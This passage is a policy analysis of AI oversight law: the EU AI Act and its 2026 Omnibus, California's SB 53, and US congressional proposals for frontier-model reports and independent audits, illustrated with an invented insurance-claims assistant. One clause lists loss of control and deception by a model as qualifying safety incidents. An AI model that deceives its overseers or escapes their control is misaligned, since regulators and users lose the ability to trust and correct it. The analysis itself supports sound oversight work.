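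Reviewers also need protection from the developer, which the AI Evaluator Forum asks for in its letter. A reviewer can have more to fear from being frank than from being wrong, because a contract usually lets the developer punish the reviewer for disclosing too much, while an insurer that relied on a lenient report may have no contract with the reviewer.

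## What the law requires

A developer that dislikes its reviewer can hire another or go without, unless the law prevents it. The EU has a broad AI law that includes documentation duties, and California has a narrower one for the most advanced models. Members of the US Congress have proposed requiring outside reviews, but only for companies far larger than the one behind the claims assistant, an example whose details and figures are again invented.

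### The EU's technical file

The EU's AI Act sets heavy requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, these include stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, as well as parts of products that already have safety rules. The claims developer might argue that its assistant only summarises papers for a person who makes the decision, but a regulator might disagree and treat the assistant as high-risk.

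The developer must then keep a technical file, and Annex IV of the Act lists its minimum contents. The file must show that the system meets the law's requirements, clearly enough for regulators and outside assessors to check. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets smaller companies provide the same elements on a simplified form. The European Commission must draw up the form, and outside assessors must accept it. This concession is sensible if the form requires the same facts in fewer words, since a small developer's omission rate matters as much to a claimant as a large one's.

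The file must also contain a plan for post-market monitoring, which means watching how the system behaves after release. A regulator can then compare the monitoring the developer promised with the monitoring it did. But if the plan is only "we will monitor for errors", almost any monitoring would satisfy it. The Commission has until September 2, 2027, to publish guidance with a template. In the template, it could ask developers how much of the system's activity they will monitor and what share of errors their detector catches.

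The Omnibus also adds detail on what companies must tell each other. If an insurer turns a software company's general summarising tool into a high-risk system, the software company must give the insurer enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about "known limitations and failure modes", and let it test the system. This duty doesn't apply if the software company has clearly specified that nobody may turn its tool into a high-risk system. Many suppliers will probably add that restriction to their terms, and they then won't have to tell a buyer who ignores it about the tool's failures.

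The rule for suppliers of components is better. A company that makes a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each supplier of its model, tools or other parts that states what information and technical access the supplier will provide. The claims developer could use this agreement to require notice of any change to the base model. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Omnibus made breaches of both rules punishable by fines.

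### Who assesses a high-risk system

The developer often assesses its own system. The Omnibus lists the types of system that outside assessors, called notified bodies, can be approved to examine. Apart from regulated products, the list covers only three uses, all biometric: identifying people remotely, sorting them into categories and recognising their emotions.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties begin |
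|---|---|---|
| Part of a regulated product | An outside body if the product's own safety law requires one; otherwise the manufacturer may be able to | August 2, 2028 |
| Biometric system | An outside body in some cases | December 2, 2027 |
| Other stand-alone system | The developer | December 2, 2027 |

Some product laws let manufacturers avoid outside assessment by following official standards. Adding AI to a product doesn't by itself remove that option, but to use it, the manufacturer must also follow standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

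The claims developer would therefore both write the technical file and decide whether it was good enough. A national regulator could examine the file later, but probably wouldn't check whether it included a test on handwritten claims unless somebody complained.

The arrangement is more independent for some systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises. If such a system needs an outside assessment before release, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and entrusts it to a notified body. The body acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the job immediately if it does the work badly. The developer still pays the body directly but doesn't choose it, which removes part of the problem found among the pollution auditors in Gujarat. Few systems will qualify, because the AI Office doesn't supervise AI in regulated products. Those that do will mainly be biometric systems from companies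 that also built the underlying model, or that run a very large online platform or search engine.

### The postponement

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for regulated products. It was published on July 24, 2026, and took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

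A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. If the claims developer releases a version in November 2027, it can keep selling that version without a technical file. Replacing the base model would probably count as a significant change, so the developer would have a reason to keep an old model that omits more exclusions. Regulators could reduce this incentive by publishing examples of changes that don't end the exemption.

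The delay gives the Commission time to prepare guidance, but little of that guidance will reach developers early. The monitoring template is due only three months before the first duties begin, and a developer can't monitor sessions it has already deleted. The claims developer would do better to start keeping records now.

### General-purpose models and the AI Office

The postponement doesn't cover companies that make general-purpose models. Besides publishing the summary of training content, they must keep the documents listed in Annexes XI and XII of the Act. A code of practice covers how they can meet their duties, and includes a documentation form and commitments on safety reports and external evaluation. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must regularly evaluate whether companies that follow the code are achieving its objectives, and publish its view of whether the code is adequate. That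 evaluation will be more useful if officials compare some of the completed forms with the companies' records.

The Omnibus also gives the AI Office sole authority over many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The claims developer adapts another company's model, so it would normally answer to a national regulator. If the supplier of that model launched its own claims assistant, the AI Office could be in charge of it.

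The AI Office has most of the powers a good reviewer would want. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff, order access to a system, and require the company to keep documents it might otherwise delete. It can also appoint independent experts and auditors to help. These powers matter because, as the claims reviewer found, evidence of an unpublished test is more likely to appear in timesheets than in the file prepared for officials.

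The AI Office can ask a company for information by simple request or by formal decision. The company may ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. In a formal decision, the office must also warn the company that it can be fined for an incomplete answer. For example, if the office asked for every test of omissions and the company sent the results for typed claims but not for handwritten ones, the answer would be incomplete even if each figure was accurate.

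A company that refuses an inspection or a formal request can have to pay up to a further 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. For a company that takes in €1 million a day, that is up to €50,000 a day. The AI Office must publish its non-compliance decisions, including the company's name and any penalty, so customers will at least learn about completed cases.

### SB 53 and similar state laws

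California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, addresses risks from the most advanced models, so it would be of little help to someone worried about missing exclusion clauses. AB 2013, the state's training data law, covers many more products.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. It relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies can then verify what the companies say.

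How well this works depends heavily on the detail in each company's framework, the document that sets out how it manages these risks. If a company writes "we test for serious risks before release", almost any test would satisfy the framework. If it writes "we delay a release when the measured rate is above 5%", an official can check the log. Ziosi and colleagues say the choices California faces as it puts the law into practice include how detailed the frameworks should be, which companies such policies should cover, and how officials should sort through incident reports.

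Verification also needs work. Ziosi and colleagues support the law as a first step, but conclude that California has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Their report discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in Illinois and New York, where the law is called the RAISE Act. Federal legislation could limit all three.

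### The Great American AI Act draft

On June 4, 2026, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes it as a 269-page discussion draft, meant to gather comments before a bill's formal introduction. The draft therefore places no duties on anyone.

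Section 111 covers companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had over $50 million in revenue the previous year. Each time such a company released a new or substantially changed model, it would have to publish a report covering the model's intended use, its restrictions, the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and how far third parties took part. Companies with over $500 million in revenue would also have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. If they changed it materially, they would have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

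These reports would leave out much of what an insurer needs. Section 111 doesn't require the sources of the training data, ordinary error rates or the share of use that the company monitors. "Catastrophic" means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The harm from a model that regularly misread insurance policies would fall well below that threshold.

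The ban on false statements would be narrow. A company could not knowingly make an inaccurate statement in a model report, or convey a false impression, about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith would be exempt. The phrase "false impression" is useful because it could cover a report that includes only favourable test results. But the ban wouldn't apply to the same claim in an advertisement, or to an error the company didn't know about, such as a misplaced decimal point.

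The rule on redactions is better. A company could remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it would have to describe the kind of information it removed, give a reason and keep the original for five years. A later reviewer could then check whether the reason was true.

Section 112 would require the companies with over $500 million in revenue to hire a licensed reviewer, called an independent verification organization, within a year of the law's passage and twice a year after that. The reviewer would check whether the company had followed the law and its own framework, and whether the framework was good enough. The reviewer could see unredacted records and interview staff, and would have to report any material limits on its access. The lead reviewer would sign a statement that the report is accurate and omits nothing material.

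The draft also addresses two weaknesses of voluntary reviews. If new information invalidated an earlier finding, the reviewer would have to tell the government within seven days. The company would have to state what it was doing about each recommendation and include the reviewer's signed opinion on whether that was adequate. A compulsory reply would be a large change, since the Belfer Center's researchers found so few public responses to outsiders' findings. But the public wouldn't see these replies, because the reports would go to a centre in the Commerce Department and to state attorneys general who asked for them, and would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The centre would publish only summaries of the combined findings.

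Reviewers would have odd incentives. People harmed in a catastrophe couldn't sue a reviewer for careless work, only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. But the government would have to revoke a reviewer's licence if a model the reviewer had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection, even if the reviewer had warned the company about the fault. It would be fairer to punish careless reviewers and spare those whose warnings companies ignored. The company would also still choose its reviewer.

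Section 123 would give NIST 180 days to start a pilot program for a voluntary model documentation template. The suggested fields include the model's name, developer, release date, languages and terms of service, but not its limitations or test results. NIST's draft AI 300-1 is already much fuller. NIST would also have to report to Congress on whether the program worked, which is the most useful part of section 123 because hardly anyone has tested whether such templates help readers.

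In return for these duties, the draft would stop states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The federal duties would also expire after three years. Companies would have the first year to prepare, so the frameworks and reviews might be compulsory for only about two years.

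### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act*, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill grew out of the June proposal but changes who must do what.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on new models | Developers with over $50 million in yearly revenue | All developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
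| Published framework | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years |
| Check that the company follows its framework | Licensed reviewer, twice a year | Independent auditor, every year, for the same companies |
| Judgment of whether its protections are adequate | The same licensed reviewer | Licensed reviewer, for companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over three years |
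| Who sees the results | Government; the public gets combined summaries | The public gets a redacted copy of the yearly audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | The same, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

The public audit report is the biggest improvement for outside readers. The spending test also makes sense, because a company can build a dangerous model before it has many customers. But the requirements apply only to companies that also meet a sales test, so one that had spent $5 billion on AI and sold almost nothing wouldn't need a framework or an audit.

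The *FRONTIER Act* bars a company from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, although the company may pay for the audit. It also protects a reviewer's licence if the reviewer identified a fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and the model failed only because the company didn't follow the advice.

Other changes weaken the June version. The draft counted any failure of a model's safeguards as a critical safety incident, but the bill replaces this with harm from a catastrophe. A near miss would have to qualify in another way, such as a loss of control, or deception by the model that showed a materially higher risk. Officials would have to review the size thresholds every two years, but they could only raise them. If better methods let companies train equally dangerous models with less computing power, officials couldn't lower the limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

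The lowest tier is also unclear. The computing power counted for a model includes its original training run and any later fine-tuning. Read literally, this might make a small company that fine-tunes a very large model a frontier developer that must publish reports. The sponsors may not intend that, but the claims developer's lawyer would want the wording fixed.

Unlike most reviews so far, the independent reviews in a proposed federal bill could lead to binding action. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says a licensed reviewer who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the company could challenge either. The summary also says the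 bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

The *FRONTIER Act* is not law. In September, LegiScan listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. There seems to have been no later action on the FRONTIER Act by early December. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

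### Should outside review be compulsory?

The main argument for legally requiring independent review is that the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer for it and the most likely to withdraw partway through. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that outside reviewers could reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise than an internal team.

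Cost is a weak objection to audits for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more. At $1 million each, two audits a year would take 0.4% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million. The objection is much stronger for small developers. If the claims developer earns $4 million a year, even the cheapest audit in that estimate would take 7.5% of its revenue, or $300,000. It could afford a narrower check, such as rereading 200 summaries, which would take about 33 hours at ten minutes each and would expose an invented error rate.

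Immature methods are a bigger problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework and found that its main requirements, including third-party audits, rely on methods "that do not yet exist". The Center for Democracy and Technology, which broadly favours outside assessment, also says that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are very hard to build, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

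The bills don't fully address this. Both define acceptable protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To apply this definition, a reviewer would have to estimate the chance that a model helps cause a disaster and weigh it against benefits such as faster medical research. Two honest reviewers' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. Before licensing a reviewer, the government would also have to find that every element of the reviewer's plan is adequate to ensure acceptable protection, and officials who took this requirement literally might not license anyone.

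Auditors can do much of a review without new science. They can already check whether a company ran the tests it reported, left out bad results or released a model against its own rules. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit consists mostly of such checks, so Congress could start with it and require judgments about acceptable risk later, once reviewers have shown they can agree on them.

That approach is more open to the objection that companies will produce tidy documents without becoming safer. If auditors only check whether a company follows its own framework, the company has a reason to write an undemanding one. The bill would partly address this by having officials set minimum requirements for frameworks. Those requirements should be specific, or the frameworks could be as vague as most of the EU's training-data summaries. Making pollution audits mandatory in Gujarat didn't by itself make them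 accurate, and both US proposals leave the choice of reviewer to the company.

Some people also worry that compulsory review would entrench the largest firms, which can afford compliance departments. The thresholds in both US proposals limit this risk, as do the EU's simplified form and its lower maximum fines for smaller companies. A shortage of reviewers could still shut out smaller firms. For example, if only three organisations had licences and the biggest developers booked them all year, a growing company might cross the threshold and be unable to hire a reviewer. The FRONTIER Act would require congressional auditors to report on the reviewer market every year, which would alert Congress to a shortage.

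Exempting small companies can leave harmful products without independent review. The claims assistant could mislead handlers in thousands of cases without coming near any of the US thresholds, and in the EU its developer would do its own assessment. Insurers will probably have to require independent review of such products in their contracts. Lawmakers could make that easier by extending the ban on knowingly false statements to any published test result, whatever the size of the company or the risk.
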